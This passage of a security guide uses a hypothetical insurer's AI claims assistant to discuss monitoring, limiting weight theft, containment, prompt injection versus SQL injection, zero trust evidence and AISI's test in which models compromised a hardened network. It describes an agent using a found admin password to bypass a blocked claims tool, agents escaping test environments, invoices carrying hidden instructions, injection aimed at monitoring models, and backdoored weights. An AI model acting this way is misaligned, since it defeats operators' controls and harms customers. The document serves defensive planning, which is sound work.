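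### Alerts on outgoing traffic

CISA's alert advises defenders to look for outgoing traffic that differs from a system's normal operations, bursts of high-volume activity, and disabled security tools. Unusual outgoing traffic is easier to spot on an AI cluster than on an office laptop because the cluster's servers have few legitimate destinations. The insurer's inference server doesn't need to reach any outside address, so a single attempt to do so justifies calling staff even at night.

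Alerts on what users and agents do are noisier. With 20,000 questions a day, a rule that wrongly flags one in a thousand produces 20 false alarms daily, and people will soon stop reading them carefully. One option is to have another model read the logs. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test because there was so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Security experts told the same outlet that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI works best.

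A monitoring model that reads the full logs also reads the garage's hidden instruction, so prompt injection can target the monitor as well. The insurer could let a model sort the alerts and suggest which to investigate first, but fixed rules should raise the serious ones, and only a person should be able to close them.

### How long a theft takes

Copying out the insurer's 140 gigabytes of weights (1,120 gigabits) takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, it takes about 31 hours.

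The extra time is useful only if the whole response fits inside it:

time to notice + time to reach someone with authority + time to cut the connection < transfer time

Suppose the theft starts at 18:00 on a Friday. With the limit, it finishes at about 01:00 on Sunday. If an alert goes off at 18:30 on Friday and the engineer on call can disconnect the server by 19:00, the thief has 4.5 gigabytes, or about 3 per cent of the file. If only the head of IT may disconnect it, and nobody can reach that person until 09:00 on Monday, the thief has had the complete file for 32 hours and the limit has achieved nothing. Without the limit, the thief would have had the complete file by 18:19 on Friday, before the alert.

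The 31 hours is also close to the best case for the insurer. If the limit applies to each server separately, an attacker who controls five servers can send data five times as fast, so the insurer should cap the total at the one checkpoint that all outgoing traffic passes through. A patient thief may stay well below the cap to avoid a volume alert, so the insurer should also monitor where the traffic goes. Fine-tuning often produces a small separate file, called an adapter, instead of changing all 70 billion weights. If the insurer's adapter were 500 megabytes and anyone could download the original model, the thief would need to steal only the adapter, which would take less than seven minutes to send at 10 megabits per second.

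Personal records are smaller still. The table assumes 2 kilobytes for each customer's name, address and claim summary:

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days |
| Records of 50,000 customers | 100 MB | Under 1 second | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
| One medical report | 1 MB | Under 1 second | Under 1 second | 8 seconds |

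No on-call engineer can react in 80 seconds, and a limit tight enough to block a single medical report would also stop the assistant from working. The insurer has to protect these records before a theft starts, with narrow permissions and strict rules on where data can be sent. After a theft of this kind, the logs are mainly useful for identifying whose records the thief took.

### Cutting off a user, a component or the whole system

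The insurer needs ways to stop part of the system as well as all of it, because people will hesitate to act if their only option is to shut everything down.

| What to stop | What the responder does | What the insurer loses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One user | Blocks new logins, revokes tokens, ends open sessions | One handler's access |
| The agent's power to act | Makes the claims tool read-only | Automatic changes to claims |
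| One component | Withdraws its workload identity and blocks its connections | Whatever depends on it |
| The whole system | Closes the gateway, stops agents and scheduled jobs, disables the claims tool | All AI assistance; staff work by hand |

The FBI points out that blocking an account's new logins may not end an open session. At the insurer, a handler's login token lasts eight hours. If the login service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, a thief can keep searching until the token expires, even after someone has disabled the account. The FBI's test is to open a session with a practice account, cut the account off, and confirm that the session ends while other users keep working normally.

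Withdrawing a component's identity stops the helper program from renewing its certificate, but the current certificate may remain valid for up to an hour. The responder therefore also has to block the component's connections at the other services' proxies. Isolating the machine is usually better than switching it off, which destroys the contents of its memory. In its alert, CISA asks teams to practise preserving such evidence, including memory captures, disk images and files. If the isolated component is the index, the scaffolding should show users a message that documents are unavailable, or the model may answer without them.

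Closing the gateway stops new questions but doesn't stop agents already working on a task or jobs scheduled to run at night, so the full shutdown has to cover those too. It should also work when the ordinary login service is down or controlled by the attacker, which requires a separate emergency account.

Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, told a NIST workshop that organisations should prepare for a breach by cataloguing the identities that belong to programs, mapping data flows and working out how the system can fail. They should then draw up a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

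### Authority agreed in advance

In its alert, CISA tells organisations to designate people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. The FBI is more specific and wants a written list of what happens automatically, what the on-call responder may do on standing authority, and who decides when the usual approver cannot be reached. Any action that could interrupt an essential service stays with the person who has authority over that service, who writes down the conditions for taking it offline beforehand. The FBI's examples of these conditions include confirmed control by an attacker and data theft in progress.

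At the insurer, the on-call engineer could have standing authority to disable an account, make the claims tool read-only or isolate the inference server. Acting on a false alarm would leave 2,000 people without their assistant for an hour, but the insurer could not get the file back if the engineer waited and the alarm was real. The head of claims, or a named deputy, would decide on a complete shutdown, because it affects customers waiting for money.

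Some actions are better automated, such as blocking a server that starts sending data to an unknown address. The FBI recommends starting with narrow, reversible protections, since an automatic action can interrupt legitimate work. An attacker might also trigger one on purpose. For example, if a suspicious phrase in a document shut down the whole system, a garage could stop an insurer's claims department by including that phrase in an invoice.

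Plans need rehearsal, and CISA asks for regular exercises covering attacks on public-facing systems, stolen identities, abuse of interface permissions and exposed secrets. The insurer would have to add its own exercise for an instruction hidden in a document. In one drill, the usual approver should be unreachable, so that the deputy has to decide. NIST has no finished guide to AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants in May. The report lists future work on updating the agency's general incident response guidelines, collecting evidence, and dividing duties between developers, deployers and users.

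### A clean version to return to

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends versioning and rollback, so that an organisation can return an agent to behaviour known to be good. The FBI adds that backups should, where practical, be offline and impossible to alter. The insurer can easily restore the signed weights and the stored configuration, but this does not remove a malicious invoice from the index or an instruction that an agent has saved in its memory. To remove those, the insurer has to work out from the logs when the attack began, delete what entered after that date, and import the legitimate documents again.

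The claims database is harder to restore. If the insurer restores Monday's copy on Friday, it loses four days of legitimate work. It is better to reverse only the agent's changes, which is possible if the log records what each field contained before. The insurer also needs to call the bank about any payments that have already gone out.

The insurer also cannot confirm a model's good behaviour by comparing files alone, because the same model may respond differently to identical prompts. It can rerun a fixed set of test questions, including some hostile invoices, and compare the results with those from the day it approved the system. In their October 2026 document on AI incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA list verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work as a separate practice.

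### Agents that find the weak spots themselves

That document sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Johnson reported that in summer 2026, test environments at several AI developers failed to contain their agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the three agencies say they may also apply to deployers. NSA (2026) went further and strongly encouraged all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices.

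Operators should give agents only the access their tasks need, route their network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, limit that traffic to a strict allow list. They should build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly, and write a policy that sets out how to respond to each defined scenario. They should also tell the agent plainly what its task includes and what is off limits.

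With single-use infrastructure, which is less common in ordinary offices, the operator creates a fresh machine for one task and destroys it afterwards, so nothing an agent or intruder leaves behind can affect the next task. The insurer could run each invoice comparison this way, but it would have to copy the logs off the machine before destroying it to preserve the evidence. The agencies also want operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to look for places where an agent could store a copy of model weights or run a model unmonitored.

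The most useful advice for a deployer is to design controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Suppose the insurer's agent has to mark a claim ready, but the claims tool blocks this because the amounts differ. An old script in a shared folder contains an administrator's password for the claims database. Claims handlers have ignored the script for years, but an agent searching the folder for a way to finish its task may find it in minutes and use the password, with no attacker involved. The insurer has to remove the script, change the password and make sure the agent's network rules block any direct route to the database, because neither obscurity nor an instruction to respect the tool's block is reliable protection.

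The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls before use, but allow AI testers only where an action outside their scope could not harm critical systems. They define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the insurer's proxy blocks the agent's attempt to log in as an administrator, no claim has changed and no customer has lost anything, but the security team should still investigate the attempt that day because the agent may try again through an unblocked route.

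## How far established IT security protects AI systems

Almost every protection the insurer has adopted so far, from network segments to logs that intruders cannot alter, predates language models. Official guidance treats this as a strength. The reasoning is spread over several documents, but it amounts to this:

1. AI systems are software running on ordinary machines and networks.
2. Most attacks on them use ordinary weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers.
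3. Known controls prevent such attacks or limit the damage.
4. The same controls limit the damage from attacks that work only on AI.

Therefore an organisation should put established IT security in place first.

An organisation could accept all four premises and still start with the AI-specific work, so the argument must also assume that AI-specific controls depend on ordinary ones more than the reverse. For example, the claims tool's rule against overpaying doesn't stop an attacker who can log in to the claims database directly, while a strong login helps protect the database whether or not the tool has that rule. With this assumption, the conclusion follows from the premises. The argument concerns only what to do first and doesn't claim that ordinary security is sufficient.

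### Design principles from 1975

Many of the controls go back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They were writing about large computers that many people shared, and set out eight principles for keeping those people's programs and data apart:

| Principle | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protection simple enough to inspect | A payment rule of a few lines |
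| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | The outbound allow list |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The policy engine's decision on each request |
| Open design | Don't depend on keeping the design secret | Published standards such as OAuth |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where possible | Two people for any change to the weights |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the rights its job needs | A five-minute token for searching the index |
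| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | A separate virtual machine for the model that processes invoices |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Approval prompts only for exceptions |

Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles from physical security that they thought applied less well to computers. "Work factor" means comparing the cost of defeating a protection with the attacker's resources. They considered this cost hard to calculate because attackers often find an indirect way in. "Compromise recording" means keeping a reliable record of break-ins, sometimes in place of a more elaborate way of preventing them. Both principles look more useful now, because testers can measure what an AI-driven attack costs in dollars and an organisation that assumes a breach depends on its records.

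Established IT security principles have outlasted several generations of technology, which suggests that they do not depend on any particular kind of machine. Their age is not evidence of how well they work, however. They all concern what each program is allowed to access, so they do not help a program that has legitimately opened a document recognize malicious text in it.

### SQL injection and prompt injection

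The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors support the first premise by noting that AI systems run on software and hardware, operate over networks and interact with other digital services. This is true of the insurer's gateway, login service and databases. In the same guidance, they also warn that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and that governance designed for people doesn't always apply to agents.

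David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), challenged the premise in December 2025, although the NCSC had co-written that guidance. His paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argued that security specialists were misunderstanding prompt injection by comparing it to SQL injection, an older problem.

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the insurer's website has a box for a claim number, and the site's code pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL query. An attacker can type a number followed by a condition that matches every claim, and the database will return them all. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a query containing a placeholder, and sends the customer's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database compares that value with its claim numbers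 and never interprets it as a command.

A language model receives instructions and documents as one run of text, with no built-in separation between them. Developers can train a model to prioritize some instructions, or mark text that comes from outside, but David C describes these methods as adding a distinction to a technology that doesn't make one itself. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, as SQL injection does, and advises buyers to be wary of any product that promises to "stop" it.

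SQL injection remained a problem for years even though a remedy was available. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on databases but few had protected them. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the flaw rare. Organisations are now connecting models to their applications in much the same way, but they will have no such remedy to adopt later.

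The first premise is therefore true of the machines, the network and nearly all the software, but misleading about the model. The objection applies only to the model on its own, and a system built around a model can restore some of the separation. CaMeL does this by fixing the steps of a task before any outside text arrives.

### Ordinary weaknesses, found faster

The best recent evidence for the second premise comes from agencies that respond to break-ins. By November 2026, CISA had responded to many incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out stages of an attack. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. CISA believes the frameworks extend attackers' reach but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

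The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) summarises the British agency's version of this finding. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC as saying that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But an AI agent could now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

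Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports Canadian cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by familiar, basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

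All of this evidence concerns attacks *by* AI rather than the attacks *on* AI systems described in the premise. The two overlap, because an attacker's agent that scans the insurer's network will also target the inference server. The thousands of open model servers are more direct evidence, since their owners had left them open through an ordinary configuration mistake. But they do not show what share of attacks on AI systems use ordinary weaknesses. CISA's alert contains no counts, and a spokesperson would not tell Greig how many federal agencies had suffered such breaches.

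The agencies' picture is also skewed towards attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC describes current frameworks' activity as noisy and warns that later ones may be quieter. If a garage uses a hidden instruction to get an insurer's AI system to approve one false invoice, the attack creates no such noise, and the insurer may never learn of it. Prompt injection could therefore be considerably more common than it appears from incident reports.

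There are already exceptions to this pattern. Greig reports that Amazon found Chinese hackers had allegedly used the Cairn framework to discover a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, while breaching universities in Asia. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* how an OpenAI model found and exploited several zero-days in real products, including a widely used database system.

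The agencies' forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. A year and a half later, models were carrying out such attacks in tests against a hardened network. The second premise is probably right about 2026, but an organisation buying a system that it will run for five years should not assume the premise will remain true.

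A zero-day exploit mainly defeats patching. Segmentation and narrow permissions still restrict what attackers can do once inside, whatever flaw they used, which is why the third premise includes limiting attacks as well as preventing them.

### Multifactor authentication

The effect of requiring a second factor at login (multifactor authentication) is among the better measured in security. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied commercial Microsoft accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multifactor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.22 per cent overall, and by 98.56 per cent where the password had already leaked.

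The study came from Microsoft, which sells login services, and it did not assign the second factor at random. People and companies that turn it on may also take other precautions, which may explain some of the difference, but the effect is so large that they are unlikely to explain most of it.

Results depend heavily on the kind of second factor. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking*, report a year-long study by Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego. It found that these methods blocked the following shares of attacks:

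| Second factor | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100 per cent figure for security keys means that the researchers saw no successful attacks during the study. It is little evidence of how well keys protect against an attacker who steals a session after login. Extra checks can also inconvenience legitimate users. In one of Google's experiments, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it. At the insurer, that could mean hundreds of help desk calls unless staff have a spare key.

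For an AI system, this evidence covers the handler's login and the administrators' accounts. The figures don't apply to workload identities, because the scaffolding and other programs can't confirm a login on a phone. Short-lived certificates serve a similar purpose for these programs.

### What insurers' claims show

Companies need to protect more than their accounts. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber insurance claims. Organisations that hardened their systems were more than five times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Those that tightly controlled privileged accounts were about three times less likely to have one, and those that used multifactor authentication were only about 1.4 times less likely, even when they used it widely.

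A second login factor stops 99 per cent of account takeovers but is associated with only a modest difference in incidents, partly because the two studies measure different outcomes. An intruder who cannot get past the login may exploit an unpatched server instead, so a company can have an incident even when its accounts are secure. By 2023 a second factor was also common among companies buying cyber insurance, often because insurers required it, which leaves few companies without one for comparison.

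The British government cites an even larger effect for Cyber Essentials, its scheme of five basic controls (firewalls, secure configuration, updates, access control and malware protection). By its figures, organisations with those controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims.

None of these comparisons establishes cause. A company that hardens its servers probably also has more security staff, better backups and managers who answer questionnaires accurately. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, and the British government promotes its own scheme, so both have an interest in the results. Marsh McLennan's figures are most safely read as a rough ranking of security measures, with hardening first.

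Randomised trials avoid this problem, and at least one found little benefit from training staff, a popular control that the April 2024 guidance also recommends. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Staff who received training failed only 1.7 per cent less often than those who did not. The trial tested particular formats on particular mistakes, so it does not show that training is worthless, but the insurer shouldn't count on its handlers to spot a malicious invoice.

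### Effects and costs of zero trust

Evidence about zero trust as a whole is weaker than evidence about its parts. In its 2021 data breach study, IBM found that a breach cost organisations with mature zero-trust programmes $3.28 million on average, compared with $5.04 million for those without a programme. The study covered only organisations that had been breached, so it cannot show whether zero trust prevents breaches. Organisations with mature programmes also differ from the rest in many other ways, which may explain some of the difference in cost, and IBM sells zero-trust products.

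In a 2025 study for Zscaler, which sells zero-trust services, Marsh McLennan estimated that zero trust could have reduced losses from cyber incidents by up to 31 per cent. Its analysts judged which past incidents the architecture might have stopped or reduced. This is a reasonable way to find an upper limit, but it assumes that every victim would have installed the architecture properly.

Few do so completely. Gartner (2024) surveyed 303 security leaders and found that, for most organisations, zero trust covered half or less of their systems and reduced a quarter or less of their overall risk. Only 16 per cent expected it to cover three quarters or more. The two estimates fit together. If an organisation protects half its systems and halves the risk to each, its total risk falls by:

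0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 per cent

Even this assumes that attackers do not move to the unprotected half, which for an AI system may include the old file store from which the index copies its documents.

US government audits mostly check whether agencies have completed planned steps. For example, the Government Accountability Office's *Secret Service Has Made Progress Toward Zero Trust Architecture, but Work Remains* (2022) found that the Secret Service had a plan with milestones and had made progress on several. But the agency had written the plan before the government issued its zero-trust strategy, and had not moved its public-facing systems to the newer internet protocol the government required. Such an audit can show that a programme is late or incomplete, but not how many intrusions the finished parts have stopped.

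The costs of zero trust are easier to document than its benefits. The Pentagon published its zero-trust strategy in November 2022 and aims to reach its target level by the end of fiscal year 2027. It requested about $977 million for the work in fiscal year 2025. In a Gartner survey, 62 per cent of organisations expected zero trust to raise their costs and 41 per cent expected to need more staff. An insurer with 2,000 employees would spend far less than the Pentagon, but it would also have fewer specialists to maintain the access rules.

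How long users wait depends mostly on how often the system needs a person's approval. Suppose each check by a proxy takes 10 milliseconds, an invented but plausible figure. Five checks add 0.05 seconds to a handler's question, which nobody will notice while the model takes several seconds to answer. An agent that makes 300 tool calls with two checks each takes 6 seconds longer. If a handler must confirm 80 changes a day and spends 20 seconds reading each, the approvals take almost 27 minutes a day. Most of the time saved will come from deciding which actions need approval.

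The third premise is well supported for particular controls, especially phishing-resistant login. The case for zero trust as a complete architecture rests largely on reasoning and on evidence for its individual components.

### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI had not planted an attack route for them to find.

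The network, called Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. It had three separately administered groups of Windows machines and accounts, for the office, network management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the network's protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on each computer.

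Each model started on an attacker's machine that had access to the network but no account on the Windows systems. Its task was to recover the password hash of the research group's built-in administrator, which would give it control of those machines. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The results were:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
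|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This puts a dollar figure on what Saltzer and Schroeder call the work factor, the cost of getting past a security mechanism. If secrets are worth millions and an attack costs a few hundred dollars, preventive controls alone cannot make the attack unprofitable.

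AISI's conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. Nobody monitored the network or responded to alerts. Some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which makes login secrets harder to steal from memory, were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The designers had intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines before they could reach protected services, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them skip this step by faking connections that appeared to come from inside the network.

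That last mistake weakens the result as a test of segmentation, because one of the boundaries wasn't working. But the mistake is also informative, because the network still had a faulty boundary after specialists designed it for security and a national agency reviewed it. The insurer's own firewall rules have probably had less scrutiny.

The test shows that a current model can compromise a small, carefully hardened network in less than a day if nobody is watching. Triggering an alert had no consequences, so the test doesn't show what would happen on a network with defenders, where a model would have to avoid detection and might take longer or fail. The test also did not include cloud login services, real users or an AI system to manipulate, so it did not evaluate zero trust or the insurer's assistant.

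A CISA exercise gives some idea of what defenders add. Its red team, specialists who attack an organisation with permission, targeted a government services body and a water utility at the same time. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the utility's staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The red team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

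The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the red team eventually took control of the Windows domain at both organisations, even though the utility had contained the first intrusion. Red teams often continue from a new starting point after defenders catch them, so this is weaker evidence against the utility than it sounds. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how much a good response helps. The time scales are still encouraging, because defenders who can isolate a machine in 20 minutes have many chances to interrupt a 15-hour attack if they notice it.

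Defenders must also learn from each attempt and close the route it used, so that the next one is harder. Suppose they catch nine attacks in ten, and each attempt costs the attacker $168. On average, the attacker would need ten attempts to succeed, at a total cost of $1,680. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which holds only if the organisation changes nothing after catching one.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary OpenAI customer could not simply repeat the test. That protection may not last, because anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines can remove its safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that openly downloadable models lagged the leading ones by 6 to 10 months. It later found narrower gaps, but cautions that these do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

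### Limits on attacks peculiar to AI

Because the first premise fails for the model, security depends more on the fourth. David C himself makes the best case for the fourth premise. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because designers cannot prevent it from being tricked into misusing its access. He says they should therefore reduce the consequences with fixed rules outside the model. He advises them to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and to ask what the worst outcome would be.

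The limits hold because they do not depend on the model's judgement. The index's filter on permitted readers works the same however an attacker words an instruction. The same reasoning covers other attacks, with different gaps:

| Attack | Ordinary control that limits it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hidden in an invoice | Narrow permissions, fixed payment rule | Harmful actions within those permissions; false answers |
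| Backdoor in the weights | No outgoing connections, few tools | False answers when the trigger phrase appears |
| Queries that draw out training data | Login, limits on request rates, query logs | Slow extraction by someone with a valid account |
| Inputs that use up computing power | Limits on time and requests per user | Some slowdown and extra cost |

False answers are the main exception to the fourth premise. If a poisoned document causes the assistant to state wrongly that a policy excludes flood damage, the handler may reject a valid claim. Access controls have nothing to block, because nobody has opened a forbidden file or called a tool. The insurer needs handlers to check such answers against the policy itself, which is slower and fails if they skip the check.

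David C also cites a design rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The garage may do little more than send the insurer an invoice, so a model that has read the invoice should have no access to the claims tool.

The rule is severe if applied strictly. A single claim file may contain letters from a garage, another driver and a hospital, and those three have almost no rights in common. The insurer can satisfy the rule by splitting the work, as it does with the separate invoice reader, but it would have to give up a single agent that reads everything and acts on it. David C accepts this kind of loss, and suggests that if the remaining risk is unacceptable in a system, that system may not be a good use for a language model.

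Monitoring offers some protection even against prompt injection. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls from early attempts may reveal the attack. Monitoring is less useful against attackers who can practise on their own copy of the model.

The fourth premise therefore holds for theft and unauthorised actions, with the known exception of harmful requests that an agent's valid permissions allow. It largely fails for misleading advice.

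### Is zero trust still enough?

The trade press has begun to argue that zero trust is no longer sufficient, for example in *In the age of AI-based threats, zero-trust is no longer enough* (Andrews, 2026). There is a serious case for this view beyond the problem of valid credentials.

Organisations still review many access rights every few months. A right that was too broad for a few weeks used to be a tolerable risk, but now that attackers' agents search continuously, someone may find it the same day. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security argues in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that defenders who govern access at human speed have already lost the advantage, and that companies can't fix this just by hiring more people.

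The gates are also software and have their own flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. If the insurer's proxies and containers run on Linux, an attacker with a new kernel flaw may be able to bypass even a perfectly written access rule. The policy engine is an even better target. Adding gates reduces what each intruder can reach, but it also adds code that somebody has to patch.

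The usual reply is that attackers succeed where organisations have not applied the basics. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told Zurier that companies cannot expect defensive AI to work if their basic security is broken. Both he and Katmor run companies that sell access control products, so neither is neutral. The agencies' casework supports Guccione for now, but the Zero Energy result suggests that good basic security alone will not protect against the strongest models.

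Zero trust is insufficient, as critics say, but the guidance is right to put it early. Zero trust assumes that the network is compromised, so it was never meant to keep every intruder out.

They differ more on what to fund next. Some critics favour AI systems that defend networks automatically. Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, considers such systems not yet mature enough to rely on. Narrow, reversible automatic actions are available now and carry less risk. For an insurer that already has strong logins, tested network segmentation and narrow permissions around its AI cluster, faster patching and someone to answer alerts at night are probably worth more than additional access controls.

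## Checking readiness before integration, with a worked example

Verification means gathering evidence that a control works in the system the organisation has installed. Suppose the insurer has a policy that the inference server accepts requests only from the scaffolding. The server may be configured differently, because an engineer misread the policy or made an exception during testing. The software's supplier may say that its product supports authentication, but the insurer may have left that feature off. A certificate records what an assessor checked on a certain date, and the new cluster may not have existed then. To verify the claim, somebody has to send the server a request from a machine that isn't running the scaffolding and see whether the server rejects it.

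NIST's glossary entry for *security control assessment* sets three conditions for a control: it is implemented correctly, operates as intended, and produces the desired outcome. The insurer's filter on permitted readers could meet the first two and fail the third. It might run on every search and still show a handler a legal file they shouldn't see, because the importer copied an old list of readers.

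### Examine, interview and test

*Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, the 2014 edition of NIST's guide SP 800-53A, describes three ways to get evidence. The edition that replaced it (NIST, 2022) defines a test in almost the same way.

| Method | What the assessor does | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads documents, settings and logs, or watches people work | A named person has signed for the risk | The server obeys the setting in its file |
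| Interview | Questions the people who run the system | The night engineer knows the shutdown procedure | The procedure works |
| Test | Operates a control under set conditions and compares what happens with what should happen | The server refuses a request without a credential | The server will still refuse after next week's update |

Checking most claims takes more than one method. In NIST's example on backups, the assessor has to determine whether the organisation has set a backup frequency and whether it makes backups that often. A document can establish the first point, but the second needs logs or a test.

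Organisations following the guide also choose the depth and coverage of each check. Coverage matters a lot for the insurer's network, where 14 of the 132 possible connections between services should work and 118 should fail. If one of those 118 is open by mistake, a tester who tries ten of them at random has about an 8 per cent chance (10 ÷ 118) of finding it, whereas a script can try all 132 connections in minutes.

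NIST warns that some tests can disrupt a live system or take a component offline. This is a good reason to run them before launch, when no handler depends on the assistant.

### The order of work

Each step makes the next one cheaper or more reliable:

1. **Scope and owner.** List every component and name the person accountable for the system. Without the list, nobody can tell whether the review is complete, and without the owner, nobody can act on its findings.
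2. **Threat model.** Decide which attacks matter, so that the team spends its time on those.
3. **Boundaries.** Check which connections work. A strict rule at one entrance is useless if there is another way in.
4. **Access rules.** Check what each user and program can do over the permitted connections.
5. **Configuration.** Check the servers that enforce those rules, including how they behave after a restart.
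6. **Detection and shutdown.** Find out whether the security staff noticed the tests in the earlier steps, then run a shutdown drill.
7. **Independent penetration test.** Pay outside specialists to attack the finished system.
8. **Decision.** Approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse.

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. NSA and its partners recommend having external experts test AI systems that are ready to deploy. Testers who come earlier spend expensive days finding open ports that the insurer's own staff could have found, and later changes make their results out of date. The testers should be external because the people who built the system tend to repeat their own assumptions when they test it.

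The insurer should give the testers a handler's account, a standard laptop and permission to submit invoices, since a dishonest garage could submit them too. It should also set the testers goals, such as reading a legal file, getting a false payment approved or sending customer data out. A more ambitious version, adversary simulation, imitates a real attacker's whole campaign and tests whether the defenders respond. NCSC's *Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS)* (2026) introduces a British scheme for assured providers of this service. If the testers fail, the insurer learns only that they did not succeed in the time they had.

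### Failures that stop integration

In US federal agencies, a senior official decides whether a system may operate and takes responsibility for the risk. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the official refuses if the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it immediately. A new system then stays out of service, and an existing one has to stop. The insurer can give this power to the person accountable for its cybersecurity.

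The framework leaves each organisation to judge what is unacceptable. For an AI system, these failures should stop integration:

- Someone can use a component or read its data without proving who they are.
- One stolen account or manipulated model can reach nearly everything.
- An agent can do serious, irreversible harm without a fixed rule or a person to stop it.
- Nobody would notice an attack, or nobody on duty has the authority to cut it off.
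- Nobody owns the risk.

Each of these removes a limit on the damage another fault could do. If the team has not tested for one of them, it should count that as a failure, because otherwise it could pass the review by skipping the test.

An organisation can accept a lesser weakness if a tested control limits the harm and staff could notice and correct it. The record needs the owner's name, any conditions and an expiry date. After that date, the weakness should block the system unless somebody has fixed it or the owner has reviewed new evidence and signed again. An exception with no expiry date usually becomes permanent because nobody has a reason to reopen it.

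### The insurer's review

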